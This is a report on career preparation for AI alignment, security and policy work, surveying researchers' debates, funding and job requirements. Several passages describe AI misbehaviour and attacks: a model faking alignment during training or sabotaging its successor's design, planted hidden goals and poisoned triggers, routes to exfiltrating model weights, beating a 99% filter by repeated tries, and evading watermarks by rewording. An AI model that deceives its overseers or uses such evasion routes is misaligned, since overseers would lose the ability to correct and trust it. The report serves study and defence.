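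They draw somewhat different conclusions. Leike was more optimistic about alignment in January 2026 than ever before, partly because simple changes to training had worked so well. Leike thinks researchers can leave aligning superintelligence to a model, as long as it is as good as they are at alignment research and they can trust it to do the work. They should be able to check that work because it is in their own field.

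Hubinger supports that plan but wants people to work on the harder problems now, since they may need to solve some of them before they can trust the automated researcher. Hubinger worries most about training models on long real-world tasks, such as running a company. Success at these tasks often depends on gaining money and influence, so training might produce a model with long-term goals of its own. Such a model would have a reason to act aligned during training to keep those goals, and if it acted well enough, further training would not correct them. In late 2025 Hubinger thought developers had done too little of this training to show whether the problem was real.

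Hubinger proposes using model organisms to create feedback where it doesn't yet exist. Suppose researchers plant a hidden goal in 10 of 20 models and ask a second team to find out which 10. The first team knows the answer, so the second can learn within weeks how well its methods work. But the experiment can't show whether a planted goal resembles one that arises by itself in a much more capable system, so even this very practical programme depends on a conceptual judgement.

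In a reply to Hubinger's essay, Adrià Garriga-Alonso, who previously worked at FAR.AI, argued that trial and error will be much more effective. Garriga-Alonso thinks developers can fail at alignment many times and learn from it, because no single new model will be powerful enough to take over. Garriga-Alonso also argued that each aligned model can help supervise the next, which will be only slightly smarter, and cited an experiment in which people without much expertise, assisted by AI, successfully supervised a stronger, misaligned model.

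Hubinger answered that a misaligned model wouldn't need to take over, because developers will probably use it to help design its successor, and it could sabotage that work so that the successor shares its goals. Hubinger also argued that steady exponential progress makes the gap between one model and the next keep growing. Suppose each model is 1.5 times as capable as the last. If the first scores 100, the next ones score 150, 225 and about 338, so the gaps grow from 50 to 75 to about 113, but the ratio stays the same. Hubinger's argument works if supervision gets harder as the difference grows, while Garriga-Alonso's does better if only the ratio matters. Nobody has a scale of capability good enough to tell which is right.

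Other researchers also report mixed signs. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that works on AI control, told Transformer for its article *No, alignment isn't solved* that simple oversight methods had worked better than expected. But Greenblatt expects many methods to break down once models far exceed human ability. *Worlds Where Iterative Design Succeeds?*, a 2025 response to Wentworth, explores whether people could start with an AI that mostly accepts correction and carefully work towards one that always does. It still describes trying to build a superintelligence this way as reckless and likely to fail.

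Nine months after the predecessor to *Alignment is not solved* in this debate, Hubinger was no more confident. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes a September post in which he said Anthropic did not yet have a plan to align superintelligence and was "not clearly on track" to solve the problem.

The progress of 2025 is good evidence that developers can fix problems they can see, but much weaker evidence about the problems they can't see, which are the ones that worry Wentworth and Hubinger. More improvement on the same tests would do little to settle the argument. Better evidence would come from tests in which a model's supervisors can't judge its work but somebody else can.

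### What an engineer learns, and what is left to learn

These views lead to different career advice. If Garriga-Alonso is right, newcomers who learn to run today's experiments quickly will be well prepared for later ones, but they also have less reason to enter the field. Garriga-Alonso told Anthropic's researchers to keep going and suggested that "the rest of us should go do something else". According to Transformer, Garriga-Alonso had left an AI safety job for much the same reason.

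Leike's position also favours people who can build tests and improve models against them. They would need to notice when a score has stopped measuring what they care about, a skill that is harder to practise. On Hubinger's view, someone has to train the model organisms, which can take a lot of engineering. That person or a close colleague also has to explain why we can learn anything about the real danger from a small artificial example.

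Wentworth's argument gives the least support to spending years on engineering first. Someone who spends those years on problems with quick answers may come to prefer such problems and get little practice at finding questions that nobody has asked. But Wentworth also notes that people who know little about software can't tell good software engineers from bad ones, and thinks the same is true in most fields. A theorist who will depend on other people's experiments therefore has a good reason to learn to run a few.

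Whichever view is right, daily engineering teaches people to find out why a result is wrong and to distrust results they can't reproduce, which is valuable in any empirical job. It teaches much less about whether a measurement matters, because the code runs just as well when the measurement doesn't. Before each project, a mentor can help by asking what the best possible result would let someone do, and which simple method might do it just as well.

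People can also use old research to practise judgements that would otherwise take several years to check. A newcomer could choose ten alignment proposals from 2022 or 2023, read only the original papers, and write down which ones should still work on later models and why. Then they could look up what happened. The exercise takes a few weeks, and they would learn more from comparing their reasons with a mentor's than from counting correct guesses. It works best with proposals whose later results the newcomer doesn't already know. This report has already discussed sparse autoencoders, so they would be a poor choice for its readers.

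## What is the case for preparing in mathematics or philosophy?

Engineering practice mostly teaches people to answer questions that are already well posed. Some alignment researchers think the field's most important questions haven't been posed well yet, so newcomers should learn to pose problems as well as run experiments. They call alignment "pre-paradigmatic", meaning that its researchers share no settled framework of concepts and methods.

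John Wentworth thinks alignment is in much the same condition as the study of light before Newton. His *How To Get Into Independent Research On Alignment/Agency* (2021) quotes a description of that period by the historian of science Thomas Kuhn. According to Kuhn, each writer had to rebuild the subject from its foundations and chose experiments freely, because no standard set existed. Much of the writing was aimed at rival schools.

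If Wentworth is right, nobody can yet design the right course for alignment researchers. A course teaches tools that a field has already found useful, and the tools alignment lacks may come from another subject. The argument is weaker for more settled parts of alignment, such as fixing a known fault in a current model.

### Leventov's letter to MATS

Roman Leventov, who had spent ten years as a software engineer, applied this argument to training programmes in *An open letter to SERI MATS program organisers* (2023; SERI MATS is now called MATS). Leventov argued that independent alignment researchers need to be unusually good at the philosophy of science, which examines how scientists form and test theories. Leventov's reasons were that these researchers have no agreed methods, their subject overlaps with ethics, and they usually lack the resources for the repeated experiments that company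 teams use to correct their mistakes. Many newcomers were taking machine learning courses that mostly taught engineering. Leventov thought these courses helped only people going into interpretability, and that everyone else should pay much more attention to cognitive science, the study of how minds work.

Leventov looked through the seminars for the previous MATS group and found only two on method or strategy: a debate about investing in interpretability and a class on technical writing. Leventov wanted the programme to teach good method directly because fellows had only months to learn it, while university students can pick it up from their supervisors over several years.

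One commenter called the letter "just wrong". The commenter argued that nearly all engineering makes people think concretely, and that software engineers can run experiments quickly, which makes it harder for them to stay wrong. The commenter added that aligning today's models would be excellent practice for aligning later kinds of AI.

Leventov agreed that experience of building systems is useful but thought people could learn the same lessons faster by reading about other people's failures. In Leventov's view, people doing theoretical work would gain more from some good material on how complex systems break than from years of hands-on engineering. Leventov's own career is weak support for this, because someone who has built databases for years will get much more out of an account of a database failure than someone who has never built one.

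Another part of the letter looks weaker now than it did in 2023. Leventov warned newcomers against focusing too much on language models, partly because Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, had predicted that nobody would be using the current kind in five years. More than three years into that period, the leading companies still build their main products on language models.

One commenter replied that MATS exists partly to place people at organisations such as Redwood Research and Anthropic. Leventov conceded that people who join a team with a clear agenda need much less philosophy of science, and that junior members aren't responsible for the team's strategy. Independent researchers and founders still have to work out their own strategy.

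MATS was also already doing more than Leventov had realised. It asked fellows to combine broad reading, deep work on one question and original thinking, and it had run workshops on research strategy. Leventov replied that this was most of what he had asked for in his letter.

The concession applies to most newcomers, since junior researchers usually work on somebody else's agenda and employers in 2024 had little demand for more Connectors. But it applies only to their first job. Anyone who hopes to lead research later will need to choose problems, and may get little practice at that on a team with a fixed agenda.

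### Wentworth's route into independent research

Wentworth took the other path, quitting a job as a data scientist in late 2018. He tried several things and got his first grant for alignment research about a year later. By 2021 he was making about $90,000 a year and setting his own agenda. He had no graduate degree, although he says his undergraduate courses looked a lot like a doctoral programme. In *How To Get Into Independent Research On Alignment/Agency*, he guesses that someone with his 2018 background who already knew what they wanted to do would need only a few months.

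Wentworth's *Specializing in Problems We Don't Understand* (2021) explains how to prepare for work on such problems. Enough money and specialists will reliably produce a bridge, because people basically understand bridges. They don't have that level of understanding of cancer, fusion power or neural networks, and the specialists' existing methods haven't been enough. A newcomer who learns only those methods will probably get stuck where the specialists did. Wentworth therefore recommends subjects that are useful across many fields, such as probability, algorithms, microeconomics and linear algebra.

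One of his examples is a card game called Proset. Each card has dots of various colours, and a player must find a set of cards in which every colour appears an even number of times. Suppose card A has red and blue dots, B has blue and green, C has red and green, and D has only red. Write a = 1 if you pick card A and a = 0 if you don't, and do the same for the others. Each colour then gives an equation:

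- Red: a + c + d is even
- Blue: a + b is even
- Green: b + c is even

The blue and green equations require a, b and c to be equal. Then a + c is even, so d must be 0, and the answer is to pick A, B and C. These are ordinary linear equations, except that only odd and even matter. Linear algebra gives a fast way to solve them for any number of cards, and it guarantees a solution whenever there are more cards than colours.

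The calculation is routine, and a player who had forgotten it could look it up. The hard part is noticing that a card game is a linear algebra problem. University exercises rarely teach this skill, because students can see from the chapter heading which method to use. Wentworth suggests keeping 10 to 20 unsolved problems in mind and trying each new technique on them. His own list included ageing, fusion, beating the financial markets and building a flying broomstick.

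Wentworth's *Study Guide* (2021) turns this into a reading list. It recommends breadth over depth because the first course or two in a subject teaches you what questions to ask and what to look up later. It covers about two dozen subjects and books, including differential equations, causality, game theory, biology and statistical mechanics. If each took 100 hours, the list would take about 2,400 hours, well above the top of Mukobi's range for learning research engineering. Wentworth says nobody needs to study everything on the list, and that each addition gives you more ideas to draw on.

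The list includes a fair amount of programming. Wentworth wants readers to take more than one introductory course, learn at least three very different languages, and build machine learning systems from scratch, because current systems provide evidence even for theorists. He also sometimes went beyond one or two courses in a subject, as with linear algebra, which took him three textbooks and four courses, two of them in the related subject of linear systems.

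One reader of the *Study Guide* said that nobody could cover it in a reasonable time, and that a good mentor would be more useful than any list. Another thought people should also study one or two small topics in extreme depth, because some insights only come that way. That reader had studied the theory of formal languages, which is usually taught as abstract computer science, and found that it helped predict which file formats attackers could exploit. A third came back after four years, having studied most of the list. They enjoyed using it to model the world but still didn't know whether it would help improve the world.

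By late 2024 Wentworth had become more pessimistic about the field and more demanding of newcomers. *The Field of AI Alignment* (2024) describes two imaginary graduates. Alice spends a few months on eliciting latent knowledge, correctly sees that she is making no progress, and moves to governance. Bob works on debate, produces some small results and gets more funding. If this happens often enough, most of the field ends up working on whatever is easy, whether or not it matters. Wentworth thinks that progress on the hard problems requires roughly the ability and technical knowledge of a postdoctoral physicist, and that there is no substitute for years of technical study.

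A critical reviewer of the essay replied that people are often right to choose problems they can make progress on, and that Wentworth was wrong about the technical background of MATS fellows. Another found much of the essay insightful but thought people with good research taste could also do great work by following their curiosity, without attacking the central problem directly.

Sparse autoencoders fit Wentworth's account fairly well, since people kept working on them because they could score the results quickly. His remedy has less support, because he bases his view of physicists on people he has met, including many at one theory conference, and it is too early to know whether their ideas will work. Theorists can also drift towards what is easy, because people who like proving theorems will choose problems that yield plenty of them.

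### Advice for the hardest problems

Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who had worked on the hardest parts of alignment for about ten years, wrote *Abstract advice to researchers tackling the difficult core problems of AGI alignment* (2025) for people who want to do the same. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI with the full range of human mental abilities.) The piece isn't a guide to getting a job. Benson-Tilsen thinks this research may be harder than anything people have ever done and is less important than stopping work on more capable AI.

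The guide advises researchers to question ideas they normally take for granted, such as what a value or a concept is. It also advises them to read a few central texts on alignment but not much more, since no existing list contains the right problems. This doesn't necessarily conflict with Wentworth's long syllabus, which mostly covers subjects other than alignment.

The most practical suggestion is a game called Builder/Breaker, in which you propose a way to make a safe AI and then look for the basic reason it can't work. For example, you might propose that a trusted, weaker AI check every plan a stronger one makes. The proposal fails if the stronger AI can do harm in a way the weaker one doesn't understand. You then try to generalise, perhaps to the rule that no checker can catch a danger it doesn't understand, and look for exceptions. Benson-Tilsen recommends playing five or ten times as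 much as you otherwise would. Beginners should start with complete proposals, because someone who works on only one part can push the difficulty into another without noticing.

This game is free and good practice at posing problems, but its feedback is very poor because a player can reject a sound proposal for a bad reason and never find out. Beginners should probably play with someone who knows the field and will argue back.

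Benson-Tilsen doesn't expect mathematics to provide quick answers either. In a comment on the guide, Benson-Tilsen compared aligning AGI to reaching the moon with ancient Greek technology. In this analogy, most current alignment research is like drawing better sketches of the moon, while most mathematical theory of agents is like the work that eventually led to calculus. Rocket scientists would need calculus, but getting there would take a very long time.

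### Too much background before contact with the problem?

Thomas Kwa objected to this kind of preparation in an answer to *Build knowledge base first or backchain*, a forum question about how much to learn before starting. Kwa, who had by then spent about a year preparing for alignment research, thought that working through something like Wentworth's study guide meant learning too much background before engaging with the problem. Unlike students in a settled field, who learn the mathematics that researchers already know to be useful, people entering an unsettled one might eventually need many subjects. Kwa thought it perverse to study them all before looking at problems others had already isolated, because making some progress on one of those problems would show which subjects were worth learning.

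Kwa also pointed out that mathematics doesn't remove the philosophical difficulties. Before proving that an AI has a desirable property, a researcher must decide which property is desirable and how to define it. Someone who has only read textbooks may prove theorems about the wrong thing. Kwa recommended learning the obvious mathematics first (linear algebra, basic probability and algorithms), then posing and solving small problems and picking up the rest as needed. People who want to do conceptual work should first learn how to do research, for example by completing half a doctorate or working with someone experienced.

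Another respondent to the same question defended learning some subjects in their own right, because people who learn a technique only for the problem in front of them may understand it through an unusual example and then fail to recognise it elsewhere. The card game requires that kind of recognition. But the respondent recommended studying only a base of linear algebra, probability and similar subjects this way, and looking up most of the rest when it became relevant.

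Kwa's order seems better for most people. Wentworth recommends choosing subjects because they bear on problems you care about, so his method works best for someone who already has such problems in mind. A student who follows the reading list without them gets the breadth but little of the practice that is supposed to make it useful. Kwa's objection applies less to someone already studying mathematics or physics, who doesn't have to put off alignment work to acquire the background.

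### What mathematics contributes: debate

Debate between AI systems is one mathematical idea that researchers use in alignment. It might let a checker catch problems it doesn't understand, which checkers generally can't do.

Suppose one AI claims to know the total of 1,024 numbers, and a human judge has time to look up only one of them. A second AI says the total is wrong. The first AI must then give a total for each half of the list, and the two must add up to its original claim. If the original claim is false, at least one of the new totals must be false too, and the second AI picks it out. The first AI then splits that half in the same way. After ten rounds the two systems disagree about a single number, which the judge looks up. The judge has done ten small additions and looked up one number instead of adding up the whole list.

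When Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate in 2018, they proved that if both debaters play perfectly, a judge who can do only fairly quick checks can get correct answers to any problem in the class PSPACE. These are the problems a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, even if solving them would take far too long.

The argument's weak point is its assumption of perfect play. In the example, the second AI had to know which half was wrong. On a harder question, a dishonest debater might build an argument with so many steps that its honest opponent knows the conclusion is false but can't find the mistake. Theorists have since looked for rules of debate that still work in such cases. Experimenters who used only easy questions might see debate succeed every time and miss this failure.

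RESI, the Institute for Responsible Superintelligence, wants to extend this approach to other safety problems. Its founders include cryptographers, who have experience turning vague ideas into exact definitions and designing systems that provably meet them. The institute points out that testing can find failures but can't show that a whole class of them is absent. A proof can show this if its assumptions hold for the real system, which is often the hardest thing to establish with today's neural networks.

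### What philosophy contributes: deciding what counts as interference

Kwa mentions conservatism, which roughly means avoiding drastic changes, as a property that is hard to define. Suppose a company's developers want an AI that manages its shared files to be conservative. Before they can penalise it for changing things, they have to decide what to measure changes against.

The developers could compare the files with how they were when the AI started work. But if an employee plans to delete some old records at five o'clock, the deletion would count as a change, so the AI would have a reason to block it. The developers didn't want the AI to overrule its colleagues.

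The developers could instead compare the files with how they would have been if the AI had done nothing. The records would have disappeared anyway, so the AI now has no reason to interfere. But if a disk is about to fail, the AI would be penalized for copying the files to a new disk and not for letting them disappear, which the developers didn't want either.

Developers who want to specify an AI that respects other people's decisions and still prevents accidents must decide when the AI is responsible for something it merely allows to happen. Philosophers have argued for decades about the difference between doing harm and allowing it. They haven't agreed, but they know many of the cases in which simple rules fail. Someone who has studied those cases could raise them before the developers train the model. An experiment can then show how a model behaves under each rule, but people still have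 to decide which behaviour is right.

This kind of work requires some testing on real models. A philosopher who writes a principle should be able to try it on a few hundred situations and see where the model misapplies it, which takes basic engineering skill at most.

### Who funds and hires these people?

Public money for this work has grown quickly, especially in Britain. UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* (2026) said its Alignment Project had £27 million available in total, including £5.6 million from OpenAI. For comparison, Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* (2025) estimated that Open Philanthropy, the largest charitable funder in the area, spent about $12 million on technical alignment and oversight projects in 2024.

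Two of the grants show what UK AISI wants from other disciplines. A team that includes the economists Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris is studying how rules and incentives could keep advanced AI safe. One of its subjects is memory, since developers can deliberately make an AI forget things. A company could have an AI read a confidential document, report one conclusion and forget the rest.

Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford are developing a new method for adjusting a model's weights during training. Today's methods produce strong models, but developers struggle to predict which of many possible solutions training will reach. The new method's behaviour follows a known probability distribution, which might let developers predict the result and steer training towards a safer one.

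The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government body, has a larger programme called Safeguarded AI, which Transformer put at £59 million. According to ARIA's *Funded projects*, the programme's teams include specialists in category theory, a very abstract branch of mathematics, and in formal verification, the practice of proving that a system meets its specification. ARIA's *Mathematics for Safe AI* lists grants closer to the theory of alignment, including grants for Vanessa Kosoy's mathematical theory of learning agents and Daniel Murfet's work on singular learning theory, which uses geometry to study how neural networks learn.

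Demand for philosophers is harder to measure. A separate round of 20 grants from UK AISI included a project on decision theory, which philosophers, economists and mathematicians all study. Some AI companies also employ philosophers. Amanda Askell and Joe Carlsmith wrote much of the document Anthropic published in January 2026 describing the values it wants Claude to have, and Iason Gabriel has worked on ethics and alignment at Google DeepMind. All three were experienced philosophers, so their careers are weak evidence of how many openings a new graduate will find.

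### Few posts and slow answers

Newcomers can't count on getting these grants themselves. The average is £450,000 per project (£27 million across 60 projects), and the projects UK AISI highlighted are led by well-known professors or, in one case, by a nonprofit that the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio founded. A new graduate is more likely to benefit by joining one of these groups as a doctoral student or research assistant.

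Funding can also end. UK AISI said in its announcement that applications for the next round would open in summer 2026. In a later notice on *The Alignment Project*, it says it is unlikely to run a similar programme in 2026, although it expects to offer other academic grants. Someone who had planned a year of preparation around that round would have needed other income.

Independent researchers have to convince a funder that their plan makes sense, often without results to show. Wentworth says the most common mistake among newcomers is having no account of the main obstacles to alignment or of how their work would help overcome them. He had received several grants from a charity called the Long-Term Future Fund. According to his summary of one manager's view, an applicant can persuade the fund with an unusually clear application, a reference from someone the managers trust, or public writing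 that shows the applicant understands the problem. He expects most newcomers to rely on public writing, which means publishing their reasoning and revising it after criticism before they apply.

Even an established researcher can be hard to assess. *Trying to understand John Wentworth's research agenda* is a public discussion between Wentworth and a grant evaluator who had liked much of his earlier work and was considering a new application from him. If evaluators need such discussions to assess someone they know well, a newcomer with an unusual theory may wait a long time for a useful opinion.

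Some mathematical and philosophical work on alignment may never be tested. Even a correct proof may rest on assumptions about future AI systems that nobody can test yet. AI systems can now find many proofs, so choosing what to prove may become the scarcer skill, and it is also harder to judge. Philosophical work often has no proof to check. A commenter on *Thomas Kwa's MIRI research experience* still argued strongly for investing early in making confused questions clearer, but admitted that it isn't obvious what to do about a problem that may be intractable. (MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is a nonprofit known for theoretical work on alignment.)

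Theorists can reduce the risk by following Wentworth's advice to sketch experiments that could test their ideas. Philosophers can reduce it by describing a situation in which two answers to a question would lead a developer to train a model differently. A researcher who can do neither after several months should at least discuss with someone outside the project whether to continue.

Another drawback of broad study is the time it takes. In *The Plan* (2021), Wentworth proposed first clearing up the basic confusions about agents and then building an AI that learns human values. His median estimate was that AGI was 10 to 15 years away, or between 2031 and 2036. Someone who began five years of broad study in late 2026 would finish in late 2031. By that estimate, they would have at most about five years left for research, and possibly none.

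These drawbacks are much smaller for someone who would study mathematics or philosophy anyway. A doctoral student has a supervisor, an income and a qualification that is useful elsewhere, and can try an alignment problem without making a career depend on it. An independent researcher may have none of these. Benson-Tilsen suggests doing some work that other people can assess more easily alongside the hard problems, and keeping the option to leave. Benson-Tilsen adds that people who decide the hard problems demand too much of them should admit this to themselves, rather than take a loosely related job and try to believe that it addresses those problems.

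## What is the case for preparing in security or policy?

Mathematicians and philosophers may need many years to work out how to align very capable AI, and companies are releasing powerful models in the meantime. Security specialists can make those models harder to steal or tamper with, and make it harder for a misaligned model to do damage. Policy specialists help write and enforce rules for how companies build and test models. Both kinds of work depend on skills that machine learning engineers rarely learn on the job.

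### What security does for alignment

A thief who copies a model's weights can strip out its safety training, so the alignment work on the original no longer helps. An attacker can also "poison" training data with examples that teach a model to misbehave when a secret trigger appears. Anthropic's *Staff+ Software Security Engineer* describes one team that guards against these attacks. The team designs the cryptography that protects weights and training data, and decides how people and programs must prove their identity before they can use the training systems.

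80,000 Hours' *AI security* lists AI control as another part of this work. A misaligned coding agent is a bit like a hostile employee, except that it may have wider access than any employee and can act faster than people can intervene. Security specialists have long dealt with insiders who abuse their access. They can also help countries verify agreements with each other. If two governments agree to limit large training runs, each will want proof that the other is complying, and inspectors will need equipment that a determined government can't fool.

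Machine learning engineers usually judge a system by its average performance, while an attacker needs to succeed only once. Suppose a filter blocks 99% of attempts to get dangerous instructions out of a model, which would be an excellent score on most benchmarks. If every attempt has an independent 1% chance of getting through, the chance that at least one of 300 attempts succeeds is

1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 95%

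A real attacker would do better than this by learning from each failure.

Attackers also look for ways around a defence. If a company's unreleased model has a trillion weights of two bytes each, or 2,000 gigabytes, and the company lets only 10 gigabytes a day leave its data centre, a thief would need 200 days to copy the model. But the thief could compress each weight to half a byte, losing a little accuracy, and finish in 50 days. Copying the compressed weights from four data centres at once, each with its own limit, would take less than two weeks, and bribing a technician to carry out a disk might take an afternoon. A machine learning engineer would probably think of compressing the weights, and a security specialist would probably think of the bribe. According to 80,000 Hours, people who know both fields well are rare and in great demand.

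80,000 Hours thinks most people will find it much easier to add AI knowledge to a security background than to add security skills to an AI background. The AI knowledge is mostly conceptual and people can teach it to themselves, whereas learning to think like an attacker and gaining operational experience take time and practice. Someone who has defended a network for years knows which alarms to ignore and how to shut out an intruder without stopping everyone else's work.

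80,000 Hours suggests that people early in their careers quickly become experts in one narrow subject, such as a particular way of verifying hardware. That may get them hired, but it won't give them broader experience. 80,000 Hours also warns that many AI safety organisations have few staff with practical security experience, so a beginner there may have nobody to learn from. An ordinary security job, such as one at a bank, could be better training.

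### What policy does for alignment

In October 2022 the United States restricted exports of advanced AI chips. 80,000 Hours' *Technical governance* recounts that within months the chipmaker Nvidia had a new product for Chinese customers, with the same underlying design and one specification changed just enough to avoid the restriction.

Suppose a rule covers only chips that both calculate quickly and exchange data quickly with other chips. A company can slow the data link, keep the calculating speed the same and sell a chip that is still useful for training AI. Someone who knew how engineers divide a large model among many chips might have noticed the gap in advance. To get it closed, they would also have needed to know which office was drafting the rule, when it would accept comments and who could change the wording.

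*Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues, 2024) describes three ways technical work helps policymakers. This work can show them where they need to act, for example by tracking how realistic AI-generated video has become, help them compare options, and give them ways to enforce a rule, such as tests that outside auditors can run without seeing a model's internals.

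Reuel and colleagues' guide for readers matches open problems to technical backgrounds. It lists 24 problem areas for specialists in machine learning theory, 17 for cryptographers, 12 for applied machine learning specialists, 11 for hardware engineers and eight for software engineers. These are research topics, not job openings, but they suggest a technical person can enter policy without being a machine learning engineer. Reuel and colleagues add that many governance problems mostly need non-technical solutions, such as giving the countries that AI affects a say in international decisions.

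Policy staff can also make technical research possible. *Strategy Lead*, a job advertisement from the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), mentions recent work on reforming the Computer Misuse Act, the British law against hacking. UK AISI's researchers test new kinds of attack, which existing laws can hinder. Changing such a law requires knowing which department is responsible for it, which ministers must agree and what other departments will want in return. UK AISI wants "a seasoned Whitehall operator", meaning someone experienced in central British government. It asks candidates to prepare a ministerial briefing of at most two pages, encourages them to use AI for it, and then has them explain their judgements and prompts.

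People mostly learn these things by working in government. MATS's interviewees likewise named government experience as the main thing policy candidates lacked.

### Literacy and engineering skill

A technically literate person understands a system well enough to ask useful questions about it and follow the answers. An engineer can also build it, change it or test it. Watermarking, which hides a signal in AI-generated content so that a detector can recognise it, illustrates the difference. Many policymakers like the idea, but Reuel and colleagues say it is unclear whether current methods can do what policymakers want.

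One simple method for text uses a secret key to mark half of the possible next words as "green" at each step, and the model favours those words. A human who writes 200 words will use about 100 green ones by chance, with a standard deviation of √(200 × 0.5 × 0.5), or about 7. If a 200-word text contains 140 green words, chance is an extremely unlikely explanation.

Suppose somebody rewords half of the text. The untouched half still has about 70 green words, but the reworded half has only about 50, which makes 120 in total. About 3,000 of every million human-written texts also reach 120, so a detector sensitive enough to catch the reworded text would flag them too.

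An official considering a watermarking law needs to ask about rewording and false alarms, and to understand why 3,000 wrongly accused writers might matter. They could learn this in a few days of reading. They don't need to be able to write the detector, though somebody should write one and test it on real text before the law passes.

80,000 Hours sets a similar standard for technical governance. It says people should understand how developers build modern AI and be able to follow machine learning papers, but don't necessarily need to be able to train a leading model. It recommends some programming for most of these jobs, and less for people with substantial skills in another relevant area.

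### What employers ask for

Recent job advertisements show how the requirements vary. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation has recruited researchers to attack and defend AI agents, a computer scientist to develop technical guidelines, and a social scientist to manage its partnerships with AI companies. The European Commission's *Job opportunities within the AI Office* (2026) invites technologists, lawyers and others to help enforce the EU's AI Act. Among security employers, The Alan Turing Institute, a British research institute, wants an engineer to study AI-assisted hacking, and Anthropic's *Security Labs Engineer* describes experimental work on the company's own defences.

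| Job | Main experience required | Machine learning required |
|---|---|---|
| Agent security researcher, CAISI | A year of specialised work in AI software, machine learning research or cybersecurity | Hands-on work with AI systems |
| Security Labs Engineer, Anthropic | At least seven years of software or security engineering | None, though experience with training systems helps |
| Offensive Security Engineer, The Alan Turing Institute | Strong software engineering and a working understanding of hacking | Familiarity with current methods |
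| Technology Specialist, European Commission | Any of ten specialisms, from model training to forecasting | Hands-on work in some specialisms |
| Technical guidelines, CAISI | A computer science background and skill in negotiating technical issues | Mostly literacy |
| Legal Officer, European Commission | A law degree and two to three years of relevant legal practice | Knowledge of AI's legal problems |
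| Partnerships manager, CAISI | A social science background and senior experience of policy and negotiation | Literacy, at a high level |
| Strategy Lead, AI Security Institute | Advising ministers or senior officials | Ability to grasp technical material quickly |

Few of these jobs require people to train or test models themselves. CAISI accepts expertise in cybersecurity instead of machine learning, even for its agent security team. The security jobs still require a lot of engineering, though, so they won't suit people who want to avoid programming. Anthropic wants strong Python, at least one language such as Go, Rust or C++, and enough knowledge of networks to set up isolated systems quickly.

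Technical literacy can also take a lot of work to acquire. CAISI expects its partnerships manager to have served as a "technical authority" who helped people agree on disputed questions about new technology. A social scientist would need much more than a week's reading to reach that level.

Some jobs have requirements besides skill. Applicants for The Alan Turing Institute's job must be eligible for a high level of security clearance, which can depend on their nationality and how long they have lived in the country. Newcomers should check such requirements before they spend years preparing for a particular post.

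### Does engineering earn credibility in policy?

An engineer who has trained models can tell an official when a company is wrong to call a test impossible. Officials may also trust that engineer more readily. 80,000 Hours says that people in Washington often highly value even modest credentials, such as a bachelor's degree in computer science. Its *The case for taking your technical expertise to the field of AI* (2024) argues that technical people may underrate how much they could contribute to policy.

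In *jamie b's quick takes*, jamie b draws on experience as a machine learning engineer to list what people in governance should understand, including how AI companies train, test and release models, and how their engineers think. jamie b argues that an online machine learning course teaches none of this, and that governance doesn't really require a technical background. But a year at an AI company would teach most of what is on the list, so the list also supports taking an engineering job.

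The reply is that early technical training brings most of the credibility. If a bachelor's degree already impresses people in Washington, three more years of engineering will add less and will delay government experience by just as long. People can also earn credibility by writing. Miles Brundage, in *FAQs and general advice on AI policy*, calls written output "the currency of AI policy", and 80,000 Hours thinks one widely read analysis of, say, chip rules can quickly establish someone as an expert.

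Policy fellowships offer support for both sides of the question of whether to build engineering skill first. The Horizon Fellowship places technology specialists in federal agencies, congressional offices and think tanks in Washington. It requires no policy experience, so engineers can enter late, but it also accepts expertise from coursework or serious self-study, so applicants needn't have been engineers. According to Horizon's announcement, reproduced in Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026), over 90% of former fellows moved into full-time policy or government jobs. Horizon chose these people partly for their interest in such careers, so the figure doesn't show how an average engineer would do. GovAI's *DC Summer Fellowship 2026* has no specific requirements and is open to people from engineering, political science and many other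 fields.

Delay matters more when a government suddenly needs people. In April 2026 Anthropic held back its Mythos model because it was so good at finding security flaws, and the US government later made the company temporarily disable a public version. That July, Horizon recruited for a second programme, described in *Horizon Institute for Public Service AI Rapid Response Fellowship 2026 (Funded)* (Ogar, 2026). Horizon wanted "technically literate" people who could be useful in a federal office from day one. It encouraged people with government experience to apply and preferred those who had held a security clearance. An engineer who had planned to learn about government later would have been at a disadvantage.

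### How soon do people find out whether they were right?

A security tester trying to break into a network may know by evening whether one route works, but larger questions take months. Anthropic's Security Labs projects last about six months and have agreed conditions for ending. In one, engineers build an extremely isolated mock research environment and measure how much the isolation slows researchers down.

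Some security feedback is much less reliable. A foreign intelligence service with more time and money might get in even if a tester fails. A company may also never learn that somebody has copied its model weights, so a year with no detected theft could mean that its defences worked or that it missed the theft.

Feedback on laws is slower still. The EU adopted its AI Act in 2024, but the AI Office, which enforces much of it, was not due to gain full powers until August 2026. Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* reported that fewer than a third of the office's staff worked on AI safety. The Commission expects to fill about 40 more enforcement posts during 2027, if the budget allows. Someone who helped draft the law might therefore wait until 2028 or later to see whether enforcement changes how companies build models, and even then nobody will know exactly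 what the companies would have done without it.

Policy staff do get some quick feedback, such as whether a minister took their advice or a committee accepted their amendment. This teaches them how to get a rule adopted, but they can become very good at that without learning which rules work. Before publishing a rule, officials could borrow a habit from security and ask someone who knows the technology to find the easiest way to obey its wording and defeat its purpose. Nvidia needed only months to find one, so a good tester might have found it before publication.

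### Two years of engineering or two years in government

Suppose Dana and Luis are Americans who have just finished mathematics degrees. Both can program a little and want to work on rules for AI agents. Dana spends two years as a machine learning engineer at a software company and then moves into policy. Luis spends two years on the staff of a congressional committee and takes a technical course in the evenings, about 100 hours in total, which teaches him enough to run an existing test on a model and interpret the results.

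A company now tells the committee that its agent resisted 98% of attempts to hijack it with hidden instructions. Dana could repeat the test, write new attacks for this agent and perhaps find that many more succeed. Luis could ask how the company chose its attacks and how many tries each attacker got. He would recognise a weak answer, but he would need someone like Dana to run a better test.

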